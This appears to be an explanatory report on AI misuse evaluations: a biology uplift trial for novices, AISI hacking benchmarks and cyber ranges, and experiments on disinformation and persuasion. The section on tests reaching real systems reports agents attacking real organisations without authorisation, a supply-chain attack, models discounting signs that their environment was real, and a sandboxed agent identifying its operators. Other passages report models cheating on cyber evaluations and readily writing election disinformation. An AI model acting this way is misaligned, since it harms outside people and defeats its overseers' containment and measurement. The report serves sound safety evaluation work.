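Twenty-five people dropped out or missed too many sessions, 12 from the internet group and 13 from the group with models. The main analysis kept them in their groups and counted them as not finishing. This preserves the benefit of random assignment, since people may quit for reasons related to the help they were getting. A second analysis covered only the 128 who attended at least 35 sessions.

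Active Site departed from its original plan by lowering the amount of virus that counted as success, because limited supplies had made the first target too demanding, and by choosing a statistical test better suited to small numbers. It did so before anyone analysing the data knew who had been in which group, so neither change could have been made to favour one side. One of the funders was the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers. Hong and colleagues report that the funders advised on parts of the design but had no authority over it.

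### What the participants achieved

Four of the 77 people with models completed the core sequence, compared with five of the 76 without them. The risk ratio is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The results for single tasks mostly favoured the group with models:

| Task | With models | Internet only | Risk ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids | 82% | 78% | 1.05 (0.89–1.25) |
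| Growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 (0.97–1.62) |
| Assembling DNA | 16% | 18% | 0.85 (0.42–1.69) |
| Producing a virus | 18% | 12% | 1.54 (0.72–3.29) |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% | 1.58 (0.57–4.43) |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 (0.24–2.62) |

The evidence that models help is strongest for growing cells. People with models succeeded about six days sooner on average and needed fewer attempts. Among those who attended regularly, 79.7% succeeded with models and 62.5% without, a statistically significant difference (P = 0.025). However, Hong and colleagues did not adjust for making several comparisons, and they used one-sided tests, which can detect only a benefit. A two-sided test would roughly double the P value, to about the usual 0.05 threshold for significance.

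The gain in producing a virus is harder to interpret. Participants could attempt it only after successfully growing cells, so more people with models got the chance. Among those who had grown cells, about 26% of the group with models and 21% of the internet group went on to produce the virus. Much of the apparent advantage in producing the virus may therefore come from the advantage in growing cells.

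A few capable people seem to account for most of the completed sequences. If success at assembling DNA had been unrelated to success at producing a virus, about 2% of the internet group and 3% of the group with models would have managed both. The actual figures were at least 6.6% and 5.2%, so the same people tended to do well across tasks. The main outcome therefore depended heavily on how random assignment divided those people between the groups. Active Site acknowledges in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that one or two lucky participants could change the result.

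Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in one statistical analysis. The method assumes that the effects on different tasks are related, so it uses the many successes on easier tasks to help estimate the effect on harder ones. They estimated that people with models were 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% credible interval (the range that contains the true value with 95% probability, if the assumptions hold) of 0.74 to 2.62. The same analysis gave a ratio of 1.32 for the core sequence, although the observed ratio, based on the nine people who finished, was slightly below 1. The positive estimate comes from the results on single tasks. The researchers designed this analysis after seeing how few people had finished the sequence, which makes it weaker evidence than a planned one.

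They also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps. A larger share of the group with models reached each of them except the final step of assembling DNA. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because anyone who reaches a late step has also passed the earlier ones, so a modest lead at the start of a task can carry through all its steps. An analysis that allowed for this estimated the probability that models helped people progress at between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

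### What the trial could have detected

Statistical power is the chance that a trial will detect an effect of a given size. Active Site had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the group with models to complete the core sequence. With about 75 people in each group, the trial would have had a 90% chance of detecting that difference. The tasks were much harder than expected, which reduced the trial's power.

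The calculation can be redone with the internet group's actual rate of 6.6%. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference with a one-sided test at the 5% level, the true difference has to be about 2.49 standard errors. If the true rates were 6.6% and 20%, the standard error would be

√(0.066 × 0.934 / 76 + 0.20 × 0.80 / 77) = 0.054,

or 5.4 percentage points. Multiplying by 2.49 gives 13.4 points, which is the gap between 6.6% and 20%. So the trial would probably have detected an effect only if models had roughly tripled the success rate. In terms of people, with five successes in the internet group, at least 13 of the 77 people with models would have had to finish for the result to count as significant.

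Hong and colleagues reach a similar conclusion. They calculate that the trial had a 36% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 2 and a 73% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 3. Those odds ratios would raise a 6.6% success rate to about 12% and 17%. If models had nearly doubled the success rate, the trial would have missed the effect about two times in three.

The trial found no significant difference, but its data are compatible with the models cutting the success rate to a quarter of what it would otherwise have been, or multiplying it by 2.6. The result therefore doesn't show that the models had no effect, and anyone who regards a doubling as dangerous can't use this trial to rule one out.

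But the trial does count against the large effects that many people expected. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −9.9 to 6.9 percentage points. That excludes both the rise of more than 21 points that Active Site had planned for and the 15 points implied by a survey of forecasters taken before the results were known. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 biosecurity experts, virologists and "superforecasters" (people with a record of accurate predictions) to predict the outcome. The median forecast was 12% for the internet group and 27% for the group with models. The virologists were furthest off, at 30% and 40%.

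Written tests had encouraged such expectations. Zhang and colleagues found that models raised novices' odds of answering biology questions correctly about fourfold. The gap between this result and that of the Active Site trial has to do with what people can do with an answer, or with how good the answers are when a beginner asks the questions. Better technology alone does not explain it, because the trial took place in the same period and used several of the same models.

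### Poor advice or unpractised hands

Many readers took the result as evidence that tacit knowledge holds novices back. In November 2026, researchers from SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and RAND tested this explanation by reviewing the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, by Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, focuses on one step of the DNA task, done entirely on a computer. Participants had to choose which pieces of DNA to combine and how to combine them. A model should be good at this step because it requires no manual skill.

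In the group with models, 60 people requested materials for the task, and 56 of them requested the right ones, according to the original analysis. Only 12 completed the task. On those figures, nearly four in five of the people with the right materials failed at the lab work, which looks like a lack of practical skill.

The notebooks showed that many of the 56 had requested several pieces of DNA, including the correct ones, but then used the wrong ones. In their last attempts, 27 people used an unsuitable combination and four more used an unsuitable method. Of the 29 whose choices could have worked, 12 succeeded, so the success rate at the hands-on stage could have been as high as 41%, compared with 21% on the original count.

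Of the 65 people with models who failed the task, 17 never requested materials. Another 31 made a choice that couldn't have worked, a mistake they could have corrected at a desk. The remaining 17 made a workable choice but failed afterwards.

Better advice might have made a substantial difference. If all 60 people who requested materials had made a workable choice and then succeeded at the same 41% rate, about 25 would have completed the task, or 32% of the whole group, compared with 18% of the internet group. This estimate is probably optimistic, because people who chose well may also have been more careful in the laboratory. Rodriguez and colleagues likewise caution that nobody can know whether those who chose badly would have failed later anyway.

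Bad choices could result from the participant's mistakes as well as the model's. The reanalysis found that models often gave wrong advice, and that the mid-2025 models handled badly worded questions poorly. A participant could also misread a good answer or leave out information the model needed. Hong and colleagues had already noticed that people with models requested materials sooner than the internet group but were no more likely to request the right ones.

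The trial's other results also count against the idea that manual skill is the main obstacle. Active Site had expected growing cells to be difficult because people normally learn it from a mentor, yet more than half of the internet group managed it. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, which suggests that people can learn some tacit knowledge from videos. The evidence from the participants who used models is less clear. Two in five of them never uploaded a photograph for a model to examine. Heavier use did not significantly predict success with cells, but the estimate was imprecise, and people who are struggling may ask more questions.

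Some specialists go further and deny that a lack of laboratory experience is a safeguard. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak argue that the simplest route to biological misuse requires only foundational laboratory skills, and that biosecurity professionals risk relying too heavily on novices' inexperience. Mak also worked on the reanalysis. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours interviewed the biosecurity specialist Richard Moulange, partly about "the end of the 'tacit knowledge' barrier". A summary of the interview, *AI designs genomes from scratch & outperforms virologists at lab work*, cites models' scores on the Virology Capabilities Test as evidence.

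Those scores are weak support for the claim, because a question that experts can write down and mark as right or wrong tests only the know-how they can put into words. The Active Site trial is better evidence because people had to produce something, and its results suggest that both explanations are partly right. Beginners learned individual techniques more easily than the idea of a tacit barrier implies, but 17 of the 29 people with a workable DNA design still failed, and about 94% of all participants did not complete the core sequence in eight weeks. The work was also easier than it would be for someone starting alone, since Active Site supplied the equipment and materials and didn't require participants to combine the tasks into one continuous project.

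### What newer models change

If novices mainly lack hands-on practice, a better model will help only a little, but if wrong advice stopped many of them, a model that gives better advice could help a great deal. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the important mistakes they found and handle poorly worded questions better. They conclude that trials with newer models could find a larger effect. That is plausible for the DNA task, but better answers on a computer-based step don't establish how many people would complete the whole sequence.

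Other recent evidence suggests that models remain less useful in the laboratory than elsewhere. In *LabBench* (a different test from LAB-Bench), Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) gave models the records from 20 real research decisions and asked what the laboratory should do next. The two best, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, each met about 41% of the marking criteria. They interpreted past experiments well but rarely chose the right next one, although one-sentence hints, which a novice could not supply, showed that they had the necessary knowledge. However, deciding the next step in drug research is harder than helping someone follow an established procedure, so the low scores may understate how much these models would help a novice.

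Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which found that researchers use AI heavily but get less help from it in the laboratory. Developers are working to improve that help. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced a benchmark of 100 routine tasks in which models interpret raw experimental data, because everyday work involves failed experiments and ambiguous images that tidier tests leave out. Manual skill may also come to matter less if laboratories automate physical work and let models learn from the results, a possibility raised in GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*.

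No laboratory trial of novices with 2026 models appears to have been published by early December 2026, and the reanalysis a month earlier still referred to such trials as future work. The delay has practical causes. A senior member of the Active Site project, writing for the evaluation group METR, says the trial took four people more than a year of dedicated work. It cost $1.9 million, less than the $2.9 million cost of LAB-Bench, and the author considers skilled staff harder to find than money. Developers usually have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release, and four leading models came out while the trial was running. The author therefore proposes running a trial about every six months to check whether the quicker tests used for each release are still a good guide.

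The same author warns that trials can understate what a model makes possible, because participants may be slow to learn how to use it and outside developers may take months to build helpful tools around it. Participants in a repeat with 2026 models would therefore need enough practice. The repeat would also need more participants or somewhat easier tasks, because the same design with the same low success rate would again miss most effects smaller than a tripling.

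After seeing the 2025 results, the forecasters surveyed by Parry and colleagues gave a median prediction that 7% of a group with 2026 models would complete the core sequence in a repeat of the trial, rising to 11% by 2030. They made these predictions before the reanalysis, which gives some reason to expect a higher figure.

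## Tests of hacking ability

Hacking is easier to test directly than laboratory work. Testers can build an isolated computer network, tell a model to break into it and check automatically whether it succeeded. They don't need a harmless substitute for the dangerous task, and nobody has to carry out the model's advice by hand. But in the main tests the model works alone, so the results measure the model's own capability, not the uplift it gives a human attacker.

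The three main types of test, from least to most realistic, are puzzles with a hidden answer, tasks rated by the experience or time a person would need, and cyber ranges, which simulate a whole network. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) uses all three. In early 2024 the best models could barely complete its beginner-level tasks. On 1 December 2026 it reported that two OpenAI models had beaten its hardest range in every completed run, although the range had no human defenders.

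### Puzzles with a hidden answer

In a capture-the-flag puzzle, testers give the model a self-contained target, such as a program or a small website, and ordinary software tools. They hide a "flag", usually a short piece of text, behind a security weakness in the target. The model passes if it submits the right text. A computer can check the answer, which avoids the grading problems of open-ended biology questions. US AISI (2024), the American counterpart of the British institute, used a set of these puzzles called Cybench when the two institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1.

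Puzzles leave out much of what makes a real attack difficult. In *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, Ghanem (2025) criticises them for having limited complexity, lacking realism and representing defensive monitoring poorly. Puzzle designers guarantee that a solution exists and point the model at the right target, whereas a real attacker has to find out whether there is a way in, choose among many machines and avoid alerting anyone.

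Some of these tests are now too easy for leading models. OpenAI announced a score of 100% for GPT-6 Astra on ExploitBench, a hacking benchmark. noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary on the release, points out that the model scored only 39.0% on a version rebuilt with software flaws from the previous three months, and 42.4% on a harder test called ExploitGym. The older flaws may have been in the model's training data, or the recent ones may be harder to exploit. The scores alone don't show which, but anyone who saw only the 100% would overestimate how well the model handles new flaws.

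An average score can also hide uneven skills. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an evaluation by the security company Irregular, the model averaged 100% on isolated network attack tasks and 100% on finding and exploiting flaws, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 94% and 85%. On avoiding detection, GPT-6 Astra scored 52% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 51%, a weakness that would not show up in a test where models have nothing to evade.

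A model can produce a correct flag without solving the puzzle as the designers intended, by exploiting a mistake in the set-up or finding the answer somewhere else. In July 2026 AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Some cheating takes real hacking skill, but not necessarily the skill the testers wanted to measure. Testers therefore need to read the transcripts of what the model did as well as the score. The joint test of o1 included a transcript review, and AISI has since released a tool to make such reviews easier.

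### Tasks graded by human experience and time

AISI sorts its puzzles into four levels: technical non-expert, apprentice, practitioner and expert. Apprentice-level puzzles require less than a year of experience, and expert-level puzzles typically require more than ten. The model receives the same kind of target and tools as in other puzzles. AISI averages the model's success rate at each level over several attempts.

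Leading models completed half of the apprentice-level tasks in 2025, but none could complete an expert-level task before April of that year. A year later, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's model succeeded on 73% of attempts at expert-level tasks. Part of this later success may reflect a larger allowance of tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. AISI allowed up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt on the two easier levels and up to 50 million on the two harder ones.

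Years of experience are a rough measure of difficulty, so AISI also estimates how long each task would take a human expert. Researchers then fit a curve relating a model's success rate to task length. The model's time horizon is the length at which the curve falls to a chosen success rate, such as 50% or 80%. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimates an 80% time horizon of 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which means the model would succeed four times in five on similar tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. The model itself may have worked for more or less time than that.

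At 50% reliability, the time horizon of leading models rose from under ten minutes in early 2023 to over an hour by mid-2025. AISI described this as doubling roughly every eight months, which it treated as an upper bound on the doubling time. At that rate, the horizon grows by a factor of about 2.8 a year. In February 2026 AISI estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months for the period since late 2024, which means growth by a factor of about 5.9 a year. Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends, but AISI could not yet tell whether they were exceptions or part of a new, faster trend.

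The estimate of 4.7 months stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model is left out. AISI calculates a similar doubling time, 4.2 months, from METR's tests of software engineering. The human times are less certain, because AISI timed experts on over a third of the tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. Different experts might have been faster or slower, and some tasks that people finish quickly are hard for models.

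The tests also have too few difficult tasks. Only six take a human expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 did the same with five. When a model passes nearly every task, researchers can't tell at what task length its success rate would fall to 80%, so the time horizon is little more than a lower bound. Even an accurate horizon would cover only self-contained tasks, and AISI cautions that it does not show how models would perform against defended, real-world systems.

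### Simulated networks

Real attacks require many actions in sequence across several machines. AISI built a range called The Last Ones to test whether models can carry out such an attack. The model starts with access to a simulated company network and has to complete 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely. AISI estimates that the whole attack would take a person 20 hours. Testers record whether the model finishes and, if it doesn't, how many steps it completed.

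A model that is good at individual tasks can still fail at a long sequence of them. If the 32 steps were independent and equally difficult, a model would need about a 96% chance of passing each one to finish three runs in ten. With a 73% chance at each step, it would finish about once in 24,000 runs. Real steps vary in difficulty, and a model can often retry the ones it fails, so finishing depends heavily on whether it notices and recovers from its mistakes.

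In April 2026 AISI reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the range, in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. It could not complete Cooling Tower, which AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* describes as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. The model got stuck in ordinary computer systems before reaching the industrial ones, so the failure gives little evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment.

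A later version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. The improvement from three to six on The Last Ones could easily be chance (a standard test gives P = 0.37), but the first completions of Cooling Tower suggest that the newer version really was better. AISI notes that large gains can appear between versions of the same model, without a new release. An assessment of an early version may be out of date by the time the public gets the model.

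Both ranges lacked defensive software and active defenders, and the tests did not penalize models for setting off security alerts. A real security team might have cut off an attacker after the first alert. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access.

Some people doubted that even this ability mattered much. According to Epoch AI, a research group that reviewed the public evidence on Mythos Preview, they argued that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of hacking benchmarks, yet the release of GPT-5.5 did not lead to a catastrophe. AISI's results support the comparison, since GPT-5.5 also finished The Last Ones in three of ten attempts. But harm depends on more than capability, so the absence of a catastrophe is weak evidence about what a model can do.

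### How tools and computing budget change a score

Testers usually connect a model to a scaffold, software that lets it run programs, see the results and break a long task into parts. A better scaffold can raise a model's score even if the model itself is unchanged. On SWE-bench, a software engineering benchmark, AISI found that the best scaffolds added almost 40% to the leading models' average success rate in late 2024. This advantage had narrowed by late 2025, though AISI could not determine why. AISI uses a simple scaffold when it measures time horizons, which makes models easier to compare but understates what they can do.

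Testers also limit the tokens, steps, hours or money a model can use, which keeps tests affordable. AISI explains that until recently these limits made little difference to scores, because many models lost track of their work or failed to recover from errors, so a larger budget mostly led to more failed attempts. Newer models make better use of larger budgets. On the two early ranges, performance rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the computing budget, and AISI saw no plateau.

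A logarithmic relationship means each tenfold increase in the token budget adds about the same number of steps. Suppose a model completes 10 steps with 10 million tokens and 16 with 100 million. If the pattern continued, it would complete 22 with a billion. Each additional step costs more than the last, but a well-funded attacker might still pay for it.

A low token limit can make a model fail a test it could otherwise pass. The technology news site The Decoder reports that no model AISI tested could finish The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens. A test that stopped at 10 million would have given them all a score of zero. Extra computing also helps newer models more than older ones, so a fixed limit can hide part of the improvement between generations. AISI now warns that tests with fixed limits can systematically understate what agents (models that act through tools) can do.

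AISI has good reason to keep its limit of 2.5 million tokens when measuring time horizons, because without it models succeed too often for AISI to calculate a horizon. The restricted test is useful for tracking progress, but a government that wants to know whether an attack is feasible needs results from much larger token budgets, preferably with the cost of each success.

### Zero Energy

AISI built its hardest range, Zero Energy, with the American security company SpecterOps. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cyber security agency, helped review the design. According to *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026), the range simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research, with separate office, management and research systems and automated protection on its machines. Unlike in the earlier ranges, the designers did not plant a route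 for the attacker to find.

The model received a computer with access to the network, but no login details for the company's main systems. Its only instruction was to gain administrative control of the research systems, and it had to work out how by itself. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models succeeded in every completed run and that GPT-5.6 Sol never did. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) gives the numbers of runs, which make it possible to compare the results with those from the earlier ranges:

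| Range | Model | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | none |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 (an infrastructure fault stopped a twelfth) |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

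The model succeeded in all 12 runs, which is compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a true success rate as low as about 74%. Even that rate would be a large improvement on the older model.

GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, cost $168 and used 73.1 million tokens, about 29 times as many as AISI allows in its time-horizon tests. GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. Reliability also affects the price of an attack, because a model that succeeds in three runs out of ten needs more than three runs on average for each success, whereas these models needed only one.

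AISI also observed the models forming hypotheses, designing experiments to test them, and building or repairing their own tools. It had not seen this behaviour in its previous ranges and regards it as a sign of stronger independent problem-solving.

Several conditions made the test easier than an attack on a well-run company. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and it cautions in *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that the results do not reflect performance in public use, where safeguards apply. No security team or defensive AI responded to the attacks. AISI had also turned off one standard Windows protection, which did not work well in the simulation, and the target systems had only the security updates available before September 2026.

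An error in the range's router configuration also let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the company's outer machines, so they started with more access than AISI intended. These runs don't show how often the models would have succeeded without the error. But if GPT-5.6 Sol had the same advantage, the error doesn't explain why it failed and the newer models succeeded.

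Zero Energy is also smaller than most companies' networks, has no real users and runs entirely on the company's own premises, while most organisations use cloud services. In some ways the test is harder than attacking a real network, because real networks often contain old systems and careless users that an attacker can exploit. AISI adds that better scaffolds, larger budgets or a human directing the model could improve the results. It did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker.

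Irregular, which tested GPT-6 Astra separately, found that the model could not successfully attack "fully hardened targets". The two evaluators used different targets, and "hardened" has no agreed meaning, so this finding may not contradict AISI's result. Zero Energy had much stronger protection than The Last Ones but lacked some defences a careful company would have, above all people watching for an attack. The apparent disagreement matters because OpenAI's definition of a "Critical" cyber capability, its highest rating, also refers to hardened targets.

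The next useful test would add trained defenders to a network like Zero Energy and penalise the model when they detect it. GPT-6 Astra's score of 52% on Irregular's evasion tasks suggests that detection might stop it in many runs. But that score comes from isolated tasks, and a model with 15 hours to work might find methods that are harder to detect.

### What defenders gain

Defenders can use the same ability to find weaknesses before attackers do. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes how the institute's engineers used models to look for configuration errors in the cloud systems that run its research. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it launched an initiative worth more than $100 million to help secure critical software. AISI reports that defenders have made significant advances in using recent models to find flaws.

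Security specialists helped build Zero Energy and review its design, yet the models found and used a router error that its builders had not intended. A company that ran a similar test on its own network might find such errors for a few hundred dollars in computing costs, plus the staff time to run the test safely and check the findings.

Defenders have some advantages in using models this way, because they can give a model the source code and full access to their systems and repeat the test after every change. But they have to repair each flaw, check that the repair doesn't break anything and install it on every affected machine, while an attacker needs only one machine that nobody has updated. If models find flaws faster than organisations can repair them, attackers may benefit more at first.

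The best open-weight models trailed leading closed ones by four to seven months in AISI's cyber tests, which suggests that defenders may have only months to prepare before similar abilities become widely available. After the Zero Energy result, the NCSC urged organisations to revisit their risk assessments. AISI had earlier advised installing updates promptly, controlling who has access, configuring systems securely and keeping full logs, which also applies to attacks without AI.

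### When a test reaches real systems

Realistic hacking tests can lead to real attacks. In July 2026 AISI was running a routine hacking challenge with some safety filters off. It had given the agents internet access because a real attacker would have it. On 28 July its security team noticed unusual data transfers out of its research systems. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in 10 of 122 runs had acted against real people and organisations without authorisation. Staff contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it.

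Ten runs in 122 is about 8%, but the runs covered one challenge and several models, so this is not a general rate of such behaviour. The attacks were the models' own behaviour, not misuse, but they are a hazard of testing for misuse because testers deliberately give a capable model hacking tools and remove some of its restraints.

One of the models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, had attempted a supply-chain attack, tampering with software that other people rely on. AISI later replayed the scenario and published the results in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026). Telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person did not reduce the rate of attacks. The model often described such an attack as harmful when testers asked about it separately. Written instructions or warnings are therefore a poor substitute for technical limits on what an agent can access.

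Other organisations had similar incidents. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models broke into outside systems during hacking tests. Their instructions described the exercise as a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic found that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real.

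AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after its own incident. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it then tightened controls on internet access, began monitoring evaluations in real time, and reassessed how it designs the tests and their environments. By 1 October it was able to resume most of its testing, though further security work remained.

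Test environments are hard to seal off. In April 2026 AISI placed an agent in a sandbox, an environment meant to isolate it. The agent still identified AISI by name, inferred who one of its human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of its research. In September AISI found that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. A more capable model may therefore need stronger containment even when the test hasn't changed.

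The new controls may also cause tests to understate the risk, because an agent without free access to the internet lacks information and tools that a real attacker would have. Larger computing budgets reveal more of a model's ability, but they also give it more time to act outside the test. GPT-6.2 Astra typically worked for more than 15 hours on Zero Energy. If staff read the records of such a long test only at the end, they could discover an attack many hours after it began.

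## Experiments on disinformation, persuasion and fraud

Tests of disinformation and fraud usually require human participants, because a false story or a fraudulent email works only if somebody reads it and responds. A hacking test, by contrast, can end when the model takes control of a network. Disinformation and fraud also raise four separate questions: whether a model will write false material, whether readers take it for human work, whether it changes what they believe, and whether it reaches them at all.

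Most models up to 2024 would write this kind of material, and readers often couldn't tell that a machine had written it. By 2026, chatbots that openly argued a case changed more minds than champion debaters did. But when researchers had a chatbot covertly include arguments during eight weeks of everyday use, opinions barely changed.

### Whether a model will write it

In *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*, Williams, Chan and colleagues (2024) sent 2,200 requests to each of 13 models. Half concerned false voting information, such as a changed election date, and half concerned invented stories about British members of parliament. The requests covered each stage of a campaign: news articles, profiles for fake accounts, posts and replies.

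Only three models, Llama 2, Gemma and Gemini 1.0 Pro, explicitly refused more than 10% of requests in any part of the test. They refused more often when asked to write in a right-wing voice than a left-wing one, and more often when the target was a woman or a Labour politician. Llama 2 and Gemma also refused some ordinary questions about the election. According to the version published in PLoS ONE in 2025, the researchers did not try to get around refusals, so these rates are for plain requests.

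Refusal rates may be low because the requests look harmless, and Williams and colleagues acknowledge that much of the material does. One kind of request asked only for the profile of a left-wing or right-wing resident of a named town, and a model may be unable to detect that a story about a local politician is untrue.

In *Anecdoctoring*, Cuevas, Dash and colleagues (2025) red-teamed four language models in English and Spanish for the United States and in English and Hindi for India, using false stories that fact-checkers had already recorded. Several of the models produced disinformation in more than 80% of attempts in every combination of language and country. The researchers used another language model to classify each attempt as a success or failure. When four of them checked 200 of these classifications, they agreed with almost all of those for the American material but fewer of those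 for the Indian material, where one reviewer was much stricter than the other.

The models in both studies date from 2024 or earlier, so the results are limited evidence about refusals by the newest models. But several were open-weight models, which anyone with a copy can keep using even if later models are stricter.

### Whether readers can tell

Williams and colleagues also asked 2,340 people in Britain to judge whether a human or an AI wrote each item in a set of campaign material. Each person saw items from one model mixed with an equal number written by another research team. The researchers calculated each model's "humanness", the share of its items that people labelled as human. Nine of the 13 models scored above 50%, with Llama 3 highest at 62% and Gemini 1.0 Pro second at 59%.

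Two models scored higher on average than the human writers did. This is stronger evidence that people can't tell the difference than a score above 50%, which a model could get even if people could partly tell the two apart. For example, they might label 60% of a model's items as human but 80% of the human-written ones.

The test was in some ways harder for the models to pass than real life would be. Participants knew that some of the items came from AI, and they saw 15 from the same model at each stage, which made repeated phrases easier to spot. On the other hand, the human writers were researchers with good general knowledge of the subject, not professional propagandists. Models scored lowest, at 44% on average, on the local voting story, which they had to make convincing to Londoners. A message that passes as human isn't necessarily believable, and the experiment did not measure whether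 anyone believed the stories.

### How researchers measure a change of mind

Most studies of AI persuasion are survey experiments. Participants rate their agreement with a statement, often from 0 to 100. Researchers randomly assign them either to a conversation with a chatbot that argues for the statement or to a control group, which might chat about something harmless. Everyone then rates the statement again. If the first group averages 60 afterwards and the control group 51, the effect is nine points.

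Random assignment makes the groups similar at the start, apart from chance differences, so the gap at the end can be attributed to the conversation. The first rating makes the estimate more precise and shows who was opposed at the start. A follow-up weeks or months later shows how much of the change lasted. An average shift of nine points may reflect many people each moving a little, so it doesn't mean that 9% of people switched sides.

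In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (*Science*, 2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues reported three persuasion experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average and were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model. A month after the first experiment, 36% to 42% of the effect remained.

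### What makes a chatbot persuasive

The 2025 experiments compared several ways of making a model more persuasive:

| Change | Gain in persuasion (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power in training | 1.6 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o, with different later training | 3.5 |
| Selecting the most persuasive of at least 12 draft replies (open-weight models) | 2.3 |
| An instruction to argue with facts and evidence | 2.3 |
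| Information about the individual user | 0.4 |

Tailoring messages to each person, which many people had worried about most, helped least. Selecting among draft replies matters more for misuse because it doesn't require a leading model. It raised the persuasive effect of a small version of Llama, an open-weight model, from about six points to nine, which matched or exceeded that of the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A group with modest resources could therefore build a persuasive chatbot without depending on a company that might close its account.

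Persuasive models made more factual claims, and a larger share of those claims were wrong. When the newer GPT-4o was told to argue with facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the most persuasive combinations of model and method, the chatbot made 22.1 checkable claims per conversation and 29.7% of them were inaccurate, compared with averages of 5.6 claims and 16.0% across all conditions. That is between six and seven inaccurate claims per conversation, compared with about one.

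The falsehoods may be a by-product of making so many claims. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to invent information, it did not become more persuasive, but its share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points, too small a change to establish whether false claims make a model more persuasive.

### Against debaters and canvassers

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) used the same kind of experiment to compare AI with competitive debaters and professional persuaders. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-final of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

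| Human persuaders | Their effect (points out of 100) | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

Forty-three of the debaters then spent eight hours practising against the AI that had beaten them and seeing what it would have written in their place. Their effect rose to 9.7 points, which was still 4.1 points below the AI's.

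AI's lead seems to come from the amount of information it can supply. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited AI to human length and speed, the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and AI did no better than the coached debaters. Since the advantage depends on rapid typing, it may not carry over to speech. The share of false claims in a conversation had almost no relation to whether participants felt their partner had made things up, so their own judgment offered little protection against falsehood.

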